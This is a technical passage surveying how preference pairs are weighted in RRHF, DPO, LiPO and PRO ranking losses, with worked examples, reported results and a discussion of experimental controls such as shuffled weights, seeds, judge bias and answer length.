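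## Weighting pairs in RRHF and other ranking losses

RRHF was one of the first methods to train a policy on a reward model's ranking of several responses to the same prompt, without reinforcement learning. Its ranking loss is zero for every pair that the policy already ranks correctly, so a weight designed for DPO may have a different effect in RRHF, or no effect.

### The RRHF loss

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, usually trained on six responses to each HH prompt, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset. A reward model assigned each response y_i a reward r_i. The policy's own score for the response is its average log-probability per token:

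p_i = log π(y_i|x) / |y_i|.

For every pair in which y_j has a higher reward than y_i, the ranking loss adds a hinge:

L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j).

A supervised term, −log π(y_best|x), also trains the policy to imitate the response with the highest reward. RRHF adds this term to the ranking loss with equal weight. In early tests, Yuan and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, and both gave worse results. RRHF has no reference model, so only the supervised term limits how far the ranking loss can distort the policy.

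A pair is violated if the policy gives the worse response a higher average log-probability (p_i) than the better one (p_j). The gradient then raises p_j and lowers p_i with a weight of 1, whether they differ by 0.01 or by 2. If the order is right, the weight is zero, however small the difference. DPO's factor σ(−m), by contrast, changes smoothly with the margin m. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same on-off pattern for SLiC, whose hinge also requires the better response to lead by a set margin.

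On HH, an Alpaca-7B model trained with RRHF did about as well as one trained with PPO. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. The starting model had an average reward of −1.18. RRHF raised it to −1.03, but only to −1.14 without the ranking loss, so most of the improvement came from the ranking loss.

### Multiplying the hinge by the reward gap

RRHF uses the rewards only to put the responses in order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, also used their size. They multiply each pair's loss by the reward gap to the power α, which for RRHF gives

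L = Σ (r_j − r_i)^α × max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π(y_best|x).

At α = 0 this is plain RRHF, and at α = 1 the force is proportional to the gap. (The paper prints the hinge the wrong way round, which would train the policy only on pairs it already ranks correctly. The formula here uses the hinge of Yuan and colleagues.)

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and the policy gives them average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.1. The table uses α = 0.5.

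| Pair | Reward gap | Policy's ranking | Force in RRHF | Force with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | Wrong by 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A over C | 3.0 | Wrong by 0.1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B over C | 2.5 | Right by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain RRHF pushes B and C down equally, although B is nearly as good as A. With the weights, it pushes C down 2.4 times as hard as B. The third pair's weight of 1.58 has no effect because it multiplies zero.

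The weights hardly change the final log-probabilities in this example. If the ranking loss's gradient updates each response's log-probability directly, without the supervised term, plain RRHF stops with A and B at −1.083 and C at −1.133, while the weighted version stops with A and B at −1.079 and C at −1.142. A pair's hinge loss becomes zero as soon as its order is right, so weights matter mainly when training stops early or when improving one pair worsens another.

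The weights also change the balance between the ranking loss and the supervised term. Gaps above 1 strengthen the ranking loss, and gaps below 1 weaken it. Rescaling the weights to average 1 on violated pairs would remove most of this effect.

In DPO, the gap multiplies the existing factor σ(−m). But DPO's labels can come from people, and the reward model may score the rejected response higher, which makes the gap negative. The formula then fails at α = 0.5, because a negative number has no real square root. At α = 1, the loss becomes negative and falls without limit as the margin falls. A developer needs a separate rule for these pairs, such as giving them a weight of zero.

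### A model that reads both responses

An ordinary reward model scores each response without seeing the other. Wang and colleagues trained a difference model that reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the gap directly. Its training loss has three parts:

- The main part rewards a positive output when the first response is better and a negative output when the second is better.
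- A duplication penalty, f(x, y, y)², keeps the output near zero when both responses are the same.
- A reversal penalty, [f(x, y₁, y₂) + f(x, y₂, y₁)]², makes the output change sign when the responses swap places.

On the HH test set, the difference model ranked 71.5% of pairs correctly after one epoch, compared with 67.5% for a reward model built from the same Alpaca-7B. Without the two penalties, it ranked 70.8% correctly. Its accuracy also rose with the predicted gap, from 62.6% for gaps below 1 to 97.7% for gaps of at least 3, so a large predicted gap is good evidence that the ranking is correct.

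The difference model scores responses in pairs, which takes longer when there are many responses, since six responses form 15 pairs. On the six-response HH data, scoring took about four hours with the difference model and 55 minutes with the reward model. One epoch of RRHF training took 20 hours.

### Results on HH and TL;DR

Wang and colleagues used one reward model to train RRHF and another to weight DPO's pairs, so each reward model can serve as a held-out evaluator of the other method. The weights come from ordinary reward models. The table gives average rewards on HH with beam search, which generates text while keeping several candidates at once.

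| Policy | RRHF's reward model | DPO's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | −1.106 | 0.200 |
| RRHF | −0.833 | 0.017 |
| RRHF, α = 0.5 | −0.765 | 0.107 |
| RRHF, α = 1 | −0.778 | 0.146 |
| DPO | −1.010 | 0.210 |
| DPO, α = 0.5 | −0.961 | 0.285 |
| DPO, α = 1 | −0.962 | 0.290 |

The weights raised every score, including those from the held-out model. But that model still scored all three RRHF policies below Alpaca before RRHF training. By that measure, RRHF made the policy worse, and the weights reduced this drop in score by 50% to 70%.

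On TL;DR, with greedy decoding, the weights raised the average reward from −0.62 to 0.27 for RRHF and from 3.03 to 3.46 for DPO. With beam search, RRHF's reward barely changed (0.85 to 0.86) and DPO's rose from 4.03 to 4.57. These scores are weaker evidence because they apparently come from the reward model that supplied the weights.

Three language models, including GPT-4, then compared weighted and unweighted policies on 300 prompts from each dataset. The table gives their majority verdicts.

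| Method and dataset | Weighted better | Unweighted better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF on HH | 79.0% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| RRHF on TL;DR | 47.7% | 38.0% | 14.3% |
| DPO on HH | 41.7% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| DPO on TL;DR | 49.7% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The difference between wins and losses has a sampling error of about 5 points, so only the HH result for RRHF is clear. The other three results are in the same direction but could be noise.

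In the human evaluation, three graduate students compared RRHF policies trained with weights from the difference model against ones trained with weights from the reward model, and preferred the difference model's by 45% to 39%. That gap is also within the noise, and no human evaluation compared weighted with unweighted training. All these results date from 2024 and concern models with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues warn that they may not hold for larger models.

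### Two later versions

*JarvisIR* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) weights each pair by the reward gap itself (α = 1) to train an agent that selects tools for restoring photographs taken in bad weather. The reward is the sum of standardized scores from several image-quality models, so adding another model would usually widen the gaps and strengthen the ranking loss relative to the supervised term.

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) weighted each pair by σ(r_j − r_i), which gives a near-tie half the weight of a clear preference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on questions it had answered correctly all eight times, ranking the correct answers by quality. One of their quality scores is the share of comparisons an answer wins. This score lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between two answers never exceeds 1 and the weight ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73. With this score,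 the method is close to plain RRHF with a smaller ranking loss.

Another score ranked answers by how certain the model was of each token. On arithmetic problems, this version of RRHF raised accuracy from 10.6% to 29.3%, compared with 19.4% for supervised training and 16.3% for DPO with the same ranking. DPO did better on GSM8K, where the starting model scored 67.8%. With a stronger model as judge, DPO reached 75.5% and RRHF 70.3%. When the model judged its own answers, DPO reached 69.3% and RRHF fell to 55.4%.

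The self-judgments were misleading, correlating at −0.2 with the stronger judge's rankings. Hiss and colleagues suggest that RRHF suffered more because it fits the whole ranking, while their DPO uses only the best and worst answers. They also point out that RRHF has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. A weight based on the gaps between the scorer's scores can't help much when the scorer ranks the answers in the wrong order.

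### Weights that depend on the whole ranking

The weights so far look at two responses at a time. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, took a weight from search-engine ranking that also depends on where the policy currently places each response in the list. Their loss is DPO's, summed over all pairs in the list, with the weight

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|.

Here G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1, where ψ_i is response i's quality label between 0 and 1, and D(i) = log(1 + response i's current position). The first factor is large when the two responses differ in quality, and the second is large when swapping them would change which responses rank near the top.

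Suppose A, B and C have labels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table gives the weights for two ways the policy might rank them, using base-2 logarithms.

| Pair | Policy's order B, C, A | Policy's order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A over C | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In the first order, the pair with the largest weight is one that the policy ranks correctly, because swapping its two responses would put the worst response on top. RRHF's hinge loss would be zero for that pair. The weights change during training but need no stop-gradient, because positions change only in jumps and have zero gradient in between.

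Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy on eight responses per prompt. The language model PaLM 2 compared the policy's outputs with the target texts from supervised training. The 95% intervals extend about one point in each direction.

| Loss | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge on all pairs | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Whole-ranking likelihood | 67.1% | 43.3% |
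| DPO with the LiPO weight | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the weight, which added 3.1 points on HH and 1.2 on TL;DR. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the gain shrank to 1.0 points on HH but stayed about the same on TL;DR, at 1.4. Human raters chose the LiPO summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) compared a related weighted loss, LambdaRank, with another pairwise loss, BPR. LambdaRank averaged 80.7 over four tests, against 79.2 for BPR, but nearly all of that difference came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

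PRO, which Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, contrasts the best response with all the others at once, then removes it and repeats the step with the next best. It uses the same average log-probabilities p as RRHF. The first step's loss is

−log [exp(p₁/T₁) / Σ exp(p_i/T_i)].

For each worse response, the temperature T_i is 1/(r₁ − r_i), so dividing p_i by it multiplies p_i by the reward gap. The best response's temperature, T₁, is set to the smallest of the others. Song and colleagues meant this to penalize much worse responses heavily and slightly worse ones lightly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes the temperature as scaling probability gaps to match reward differences.

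The formula can do the opposite. With the rewards and log-probabilities from the RRHF example, the first step pushes B down by 0.45 and C by only 0.16. Without temperatures, the pushes are 0.37 and 0.33. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying C's by a gap of 3 makes C very improbable in the loss, which then pushes it down less. The push grows with the gap only until the gap reaches about 1/|p|, which is 0.9 here.

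The temperature also changes the push on the best response. In the example, it raises A's upward push from 0.70 to 2.88, far more than the combined downward pushes, so it acts partly like a supervised term. This may explain an odd result in the ablation by Song and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B on HH and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

| Version | Two responses | Three, one from Alpaca | Three, one from ChatGPT |
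|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |
| Without temperatures | 55.0 | 58.4 | 68.4 |
| Without the supervised term | 53.3 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| Without either | 46.2 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Removing the temperatures made almost no difference as long as the supervised term remained. Removing both badly hurt performance, especially with three responses. With two responses, both have the same temperature, so the upward and downward pushes balance and the temperature can't replace the supervised term. Text quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, is consistent with this explanation. Removing the supervised term alone lowered the overlap score from 21.5 to 9.9 with two responses, but only from 22.1 to 18.3 with three when the third came from Alpaca.

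### Adapting a performance weight to RRHF

The RRHF weights of Wang, Lin, Hiss and their colleagues depend only on the rewards. Nobody appears to have tested RRHF with weights that depend on the policy's margin or with a correction for flipped labels. The adaptations below are derived from the loss, not from experiments.

Let d be the better response's average log-probability minus the worse one's. Uni-DPO's performance weight already uses d without a reference model, so the same formula can be used in RRHF. It won't have the same effect, though, because in Uni-DPO the weight mainly reduces training on pairs the policy has learned, and RRHF's hinge already removes those.

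The only remaining effect is a mild preference for the worst violations. With the Uni-DPO settings used earlier (β = 2, τ = 0.8, γ = 3), the weight is 0.33 at d = 0, 0.45 at d = −0.2 and 0.84 at d = −1, and it never exceeds 1. The strongest violation therefore gets at most about three times the weight of the weakest. In the example with A, B and C, the near-tie between A and B would get slightly more weight than the clear preference for A over C.

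For the weight to fade gradually as the policy learns a pair, the hinge needs a positive margin δ:

w(d) × max(0, δ − d), with a stop-gradient on w.

With δ = 1, a pair at d = 0.9 still contributes to training, but with a weight of only 0.02. Yuan and colleagues left margins out because RRHF worked well without them and tuning them takes time. Replacing the hinge with DPO's logistic loss would also make the gradient vary smoothly. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a modest benefit from this change, since the logistic loss beat the hinge by 2.7 points on HH and tied with it on TL;DR.

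### Adapting a flip correction

Softening a label works badly with RRHF's hinge. If ε is the probability given to the opposite order, the loss is (1 − ε) max(0, −d) + ε max(0, d). For any ε between 0 and one half, this is lowest at d = 0, so it trains every pair toward a tie. The cDPO loss with ε = 0.2, by contrast, is lowest at a margin of 1.39.

In RRHF, reversing a label usually has the same effect as dropping the pair. Methods such as PLC-DPO flag a label when the policy contradicts it, which here means that d is negative, so the reversed hinge, max(0, d), is zero. A reversal produces a gradient only when the policy agrees with the label and other evidence indicates that the label is wrong. That evidence could come from a second reward model or from the length features that Xu and colleagues use, who reverse pairs whose predicted flip probability exceeds one half.

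rDPO's correction does carry over. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it also works in theory for SLiC's hinge and for whole rankings, but their film-review experiment included only the plain SLiC loss. Applied to RRHF's hinge, it gives

[(1 − ε) max(0, −d) − ε max(0, d)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, a violated pair gets a force of 1.33 and a satisfied pair 0.33. If a pair has ten labels and two are flipped, the forces add up to 10 when the policy has the true order wrong and to zero when it has it right, the same as with ten clean labels. But if a pair has only one label, the force never stops pushing its responses apart, and no reference model limits how far they go. The correction would therefore need a cap that switches off the force on a satisfied pair once d is large enough.

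Any correction based on the policy's own ranking also needs a warm-up. DPO's margins start at zero, but RRHF's depend from the start on which responses the initial model gives higher probability. Yuan and colleagues found that Alpaca's average log-probabilities picked the preferred HH response only 45% of the time before training and 62% after RRHF. If those figures were the policy's true accuracy and 10% of labels were flipped, only 8% of the labels the policy disagreed with would be flipped before training, fewer than in a random sample, and 15% after. Subtracting the starting model's log-probabilities would remove its initial preferences from d. RRHF's responses are normally fixed before training, so a developer could compute those values once, without keeping a reference model in memory.

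## Testing whether a weighting scheme helps

A weighted run can beat plain DPO even if its weights carry no information about which pairs are good. Weights change the size of the updates, filters change how many updates there are, and a judge may share the scorer's biases. A fair test needs to control for all three.

| Control | False gain it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random subset of the same size | Training on less data helped by itself |
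| The same number of optimizer steps | One policy simply trained for longer |
| A learning rate retuned for every method | The weights worked as a better learning rate |
| The same weights, shuffled among the pairs | Any uneven weighting would have helped |
| Several random seeds | One run was lucky |
| A judge unrelated to the scorer | The policy learned the scorer's biases |

### Subsets, steps and seeds

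Training on fewer pairs can help even when they are chosen at random, as Qi and colleagues found on Skywork. Huang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing their selected 40% with a random 40%, and still found gains of 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. The main comparison by Gao and colleagues lacks this control, since it compares Selective DPO, which keeps half of the pairs, with methods trained on all of them. Gao and colleagues' learning curves partly compensate by showing checkpoints of ordinary DPO alongside checkpoints of runs on the easy half.

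A filter that keeps half of the pairs halves the number of updates per epoch. Training for two epochs restores the original number of updates but shows the policy each remaining pair twice, so a careful test includes both one-epoch and two-epoch runs.

The result can depend on how long the models are trained. The table shows how many points higher the win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were than that of DPO in experiments by Luo and colleagues, when all three were trained on the same data for the same number of epochs.

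| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO, one epoch | PLC-DPO, two epochs | RW-DPO, one epoch | RW-DPO, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 20.6 |

With no added flips, DPO largely caught up with the weighted method in the second epoch. With 30% of labels flipped, the weighted method's lead more than tripled during that epoch. Stopping the test after one epoch would have overstated the benefit of weighting on the original labels and understated it on the noisy ones.

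Results also vary between runs. In the two-epoch experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. If it is typically 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1, and a gap of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Using three seeds per method reduces that standard deviation to 1.2. When Peng and colleagues removed one of Uni-DPO's weights, scores dropped by 1.7 to 4.1 points, which is about the size of difference that chance could produce. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it comes from differences between the trained policies.

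### Weights that work as a learning rate

Under plain gradient descent, weights that average 0.5 and are unrelated to the size of the gradients halve the average step. If DPO's learning rate was too high, the weighted run will do better simply because its steps are smaller.

Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square:

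step = η × average(g) / [√average(g²) + ε].

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying every gradient by 0.5 halves both the numerator and the square root, so the step hardly changes. (An exception arises when training also shortens any gradient above a fixed length, because the smaller gradients may escape this clipping.)

Weights that drift during training don't cancel in this way. At Adam's common settings, the numerator of its step mostly reflects the last 10 or so updates and the denominator the last 1,000. Suppose a run has 620 updates, about as many as the two-epoch runs of Luo and colleagues, and all the weights halve at the midpoint. If the gradients otherwise stay the same size, the step soon falls to about half its earlier size and recovers only to about 66% of it by the end. A weight that shrinks as the policy learns, such as Uni-DPO's performance weight,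 can therefore act as extra learning-rate decay.

Adam also can't correct for a change in the balance between two loss terms. If the loss is the weighted preference loss plus λ times a likelihood term, halving every weight has the same effect on the balance as doubling λ. This changes the direction of the combined gradient, and changing the learning rate can't fix that, so a fair comparison requires a separate search over λ for the baseline.

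The optimizer matters for computing weights too. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a study of data selection for fine-tuning language models, calculated weights from the training examples' gradients. Adding these weights to a filter made the model worse when the calculation used raw gradients, but better when the calculation accounted for the optimizer's rescaling. Influence scores based on dot products of raw gradients may have the same weakness when the model is trained with Adam.

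The simplest protection is to search the same range of learning rates for every method. Gao and colleagues, in their experiments on difficulty, tuned the rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the filtered runs, which if anything favours the baseline. They found that raising or lowering the rate didn't prevent the decline when training reached the hard pairs. Luo and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO could have caught up within one epoch at a higher rate.

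Other settings also need equal treatment across methods. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences. When labels were flipped at random and every method was tuned on clean validation data, the average error was 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.632 for DPO. RW-DPO's error rose to 0.502 when its cut-off for suspicious labels was fixed at 0.85, the value used for the language model. Tuning only rDPO would therefore have made it look better than RW-DPO.

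### Shuffling the weights

*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025), which reweights ambiguous content in preference pairs, tested several weighting curves with different shapes. Most of them improved on DPO, and the paper presents this as evidence that the ambiguity it describes is real. But if curves with different shapes help, the benefit may come from something they share, such as smaller or more varied updates.

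Shuffling the weights among the pairs would show whether the scores contributed anything, and the same test would work for PLC-DPO's corrections. If the weights change during training, they need to be shuffled within each batch at every step, so that their average changes as it would have without shuffling.

The learning rate still needs retuning when the weights are shuffled. Suppose half of the pairs have a margin m of 2, half have a margin of −2, and the weight is 1 − σ(m). DPO already scales each pair's gradient by this same factor, so both the weight and the DPO factor are 0.12 for the first half and 0.88 for the second. Their product averages 0.40 with the original weights, because the largest weights multiply the largest factors, but 0.25 with shuffled weights. Under plain gradient descent, the original run would take larger steps even though the average weight is the same.

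### Judges that share the scorer's biases

Suppose a weighting method leaves the quality of answers unchanged but teaches the policy a habit that the scorer overvalues by 0.4 reward points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with the same bias would prefer the new policy 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge without it. PLC-DPO's lead shrank in this way, but didn't disappear, when Claude replaced the reward model as judge.

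A milder overlap affects much of the work on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated the dataset's responses, and models from the same family judge AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in most of these papers. A method that fits GPT-4's ratings more closely may score higher partly because it matches GPT-4's preferences. The effect isn't always large, since Uni-DPO did equally well on Arena-Hard when an open Qwen model supplied its scores.

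In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM both labelled the pairs and supplied the explicit margins used to select them, so those margins can't reveal ArmoRM's labelling errors. This overlap doesn't inflate the win rates, because a GPT-4 model judged the results.

Tuning on the same benchmark used to report results also creates a false gain. Gao and colleagues chose to keep 50% of UltraFeedback after comparing policies on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, with ArmoRM as judge. They then reported results on the same prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and they recommend AlpacaEval 2 for tuning the threshold. If ten settings are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring setting will look about 2.3 points better than it is, on average. The inflation is smaller when all settings are tested on the same prompts,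 because their errors are partly shared.

Arena-Hard is a cleaner test because its prompts weren't used to choose the threshold. There, Selective DPO beat DPO by 6.6 points for Mistral and 8.2 for Llama, so tuning on AlpacaEval 2 can't explain the whole improvement. Selective DPO beat WPO by only 0.3 and 1.0 points, which is within the noise.

### Longer answers

A method can also raise its win rate by making the policy write longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO's raw win rate was 5.2 points higher than WPO's for Mistral and 3.1 points higher for Llama. Controlling for length reduced these leads to 2.7 and 1.8 points, both small enough to be noise.

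Huang and colleagues report a gain that almost vanishes when win rates are corrected for answer length. They started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts for Llama-3-8B and added either 10,000 more from the same dataset or 10,000 rewritten prompts chosen by alignment potential. After DPO, the rewritten prompts led by 3.3 points in raw win rate but by only 0.15 points after the correction. With SimPO, the lead was 9.2 points raw and 8.0 corrected, so length explains little of that gain. Reporting both win rates and the average answer length makes such differences visible.

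### Rankings that change between experiments

The same experiment also tested rewritten prompts chosen by explicit margin alone. Adding these instead of ordinary UltraFeedback prompts lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.7 points with DPO but raised it by 5.4 points with SimPO, so a score can look harmful or useful depending on the loss.

Rankings also change when other researchers run a method. ROPO was robust to 40% flipped labels in its developers' tests, but it did worse than DPO on average in Cho and colleagues' benchmark. Baselines copied from earlier papers also make comparisons less certain. Gao and colleagues took their DPO results from the SimPO paper but reran SimPO and WPO on Llama with tuned learning rates. WPO's 4.9-point lead over DPO in their results may therefore be partly due to differences in tuning.

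The closest thing to an independent replication of PLC-DPO is the rerun by Luo and colleagues, which confirmed that PLC-DPO could beat DPO when other researchers ran it. But they used the developers' code, training recipe and reward-model judge, so any bias in those would also affect the rerun's results.

The October 2026 speech study by Vu and colleagues is more independent, because they developed neither DPO nor WPO. They tested a second model, GPT-SoVITS, in addition to the CosyVoice model discussed earlier, and used synthetic speech from a stronger model as chosen responses, in addition to the human recordings. The table gives the percentage of words that a speech recognizer got wrong at β = 0.1.

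| Speech model and chosen responses | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 |

These four settings used the chosen recordings directly. Vu and colleagues also tried a gradual approach that began with recordings that the model being trained had partly completed, and they used two test sets. WPO had the lower error rate in seven of all 16 comparisons at this β. The source of the chosen speech usually mattered more than the choice between DPO and WPO.

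WPO's largest advantage, on GPT-SoVITS with human recordings, may come from smaller updates. DPO training lowered the log-probability of fixed samples from the starting model by 2.67 per token, while WPO lowered it by only 0.50. Both methods made the speech worse, so the one that changed the model less would look better. Vu and colleagues warn that using the same β does not make update strengths equal across losses. Running DPO with a lower learning rate would show whether WPO's weights did anything more than shrink the updates.

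### Whether weights lose their effect

Even perfect weights may not help. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights on training examples have little lasting effect on a network large enough to fit all its data. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had vanished for most ratios.

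The shape of the loss explains this. If the model can fit every label, the logistic loss has no minimum, and training keeps widening the margins. For a large margin m, the loss is approximately exp(−m), so a weighted loss is

w exp(−m) = exp(−[m − ln w]).

A weight therefore works as a fixed shift in the margin. Reducing a pair's weight from 1 to 0.1 shifts the margin by 2.3, which matters a lot when margins are around 2 and hardly at all when they are around 100.

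*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and found that the effect again appeared early and then faded. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for weights that change during training. Their theorems cover linear models and very wide networks, and assume that every weight converges to a positive value and that training continues until the model fits its data.

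*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights lose influence partly because of the loss function. They keep more influence when the loss falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, than when it falls exponentially. With 1/m, a tenfold difference in weight changes the ratio between two margins rather than their difference, so it still matters when the margins are large.

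DPO uses the logistic loss, so the effect of its weights could in principle fade too. But DPO usually runs for only one to three epochs. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognize paraphrases. BERT normally trains for three or four epochs on such a task, but its predictions under the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect can last so long. For a linear model on data it can separate, the paper proves an upper bound on the distance from the final solution that shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of updates. Halving that bound could require going from 1,000 updates to 1,000,000. The paper also shows that weights affect how quickly the model learns, and that their effect is permanent when the model can't separate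 the data.

In the first epoch of DPO, the policy also sees each pair for the first time, so it can't already have memorized that pair's label. Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that the effect of weighting can last through a second epoch. RW-DPO never reversed a label in their language-model runs, so it amounted to DPO with positive, changing weights. At a flip rate of 30%, its lead over DPO grew from 5 points in the first epoch to 21 in the second. The lead would have shrunk if the effect of the weights had been fading.

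The objection is more serious for longer runs, such as the five-epoch influence experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Repeating a comparison at several stopping points would show whether the effect of the weights fades. The objection mostly doesn't apply to filtering examples or reversing labels, because these change the data that the model ends up fitting. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect where weighting did not.

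### Model sizes and use by leading laboratories

The Uni-DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO experiments used policies with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. LiPO's tests included an 11-billion-parameter policy, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 14 billion. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used its strength-weighted loss to train a 70-billion-parameter model, but this was a reward model rather than a policy. None of these experiments shows whether leading laboratories weight preference pairs when training their commercial models.

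A weighting scheme could help more or less with a larger policy. The policy's margins may be more reliable, which would improve the weights, but it may also memorize wrong labels sooner. In tests by Gao and colleagues, larger models could use more of the data, so filtering may also matter less. Models smaller than the policy can sometimes do the scoring. When the same team used 3-billion-parameter models to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, the ranking helped, but less than one from models of the policy's size.
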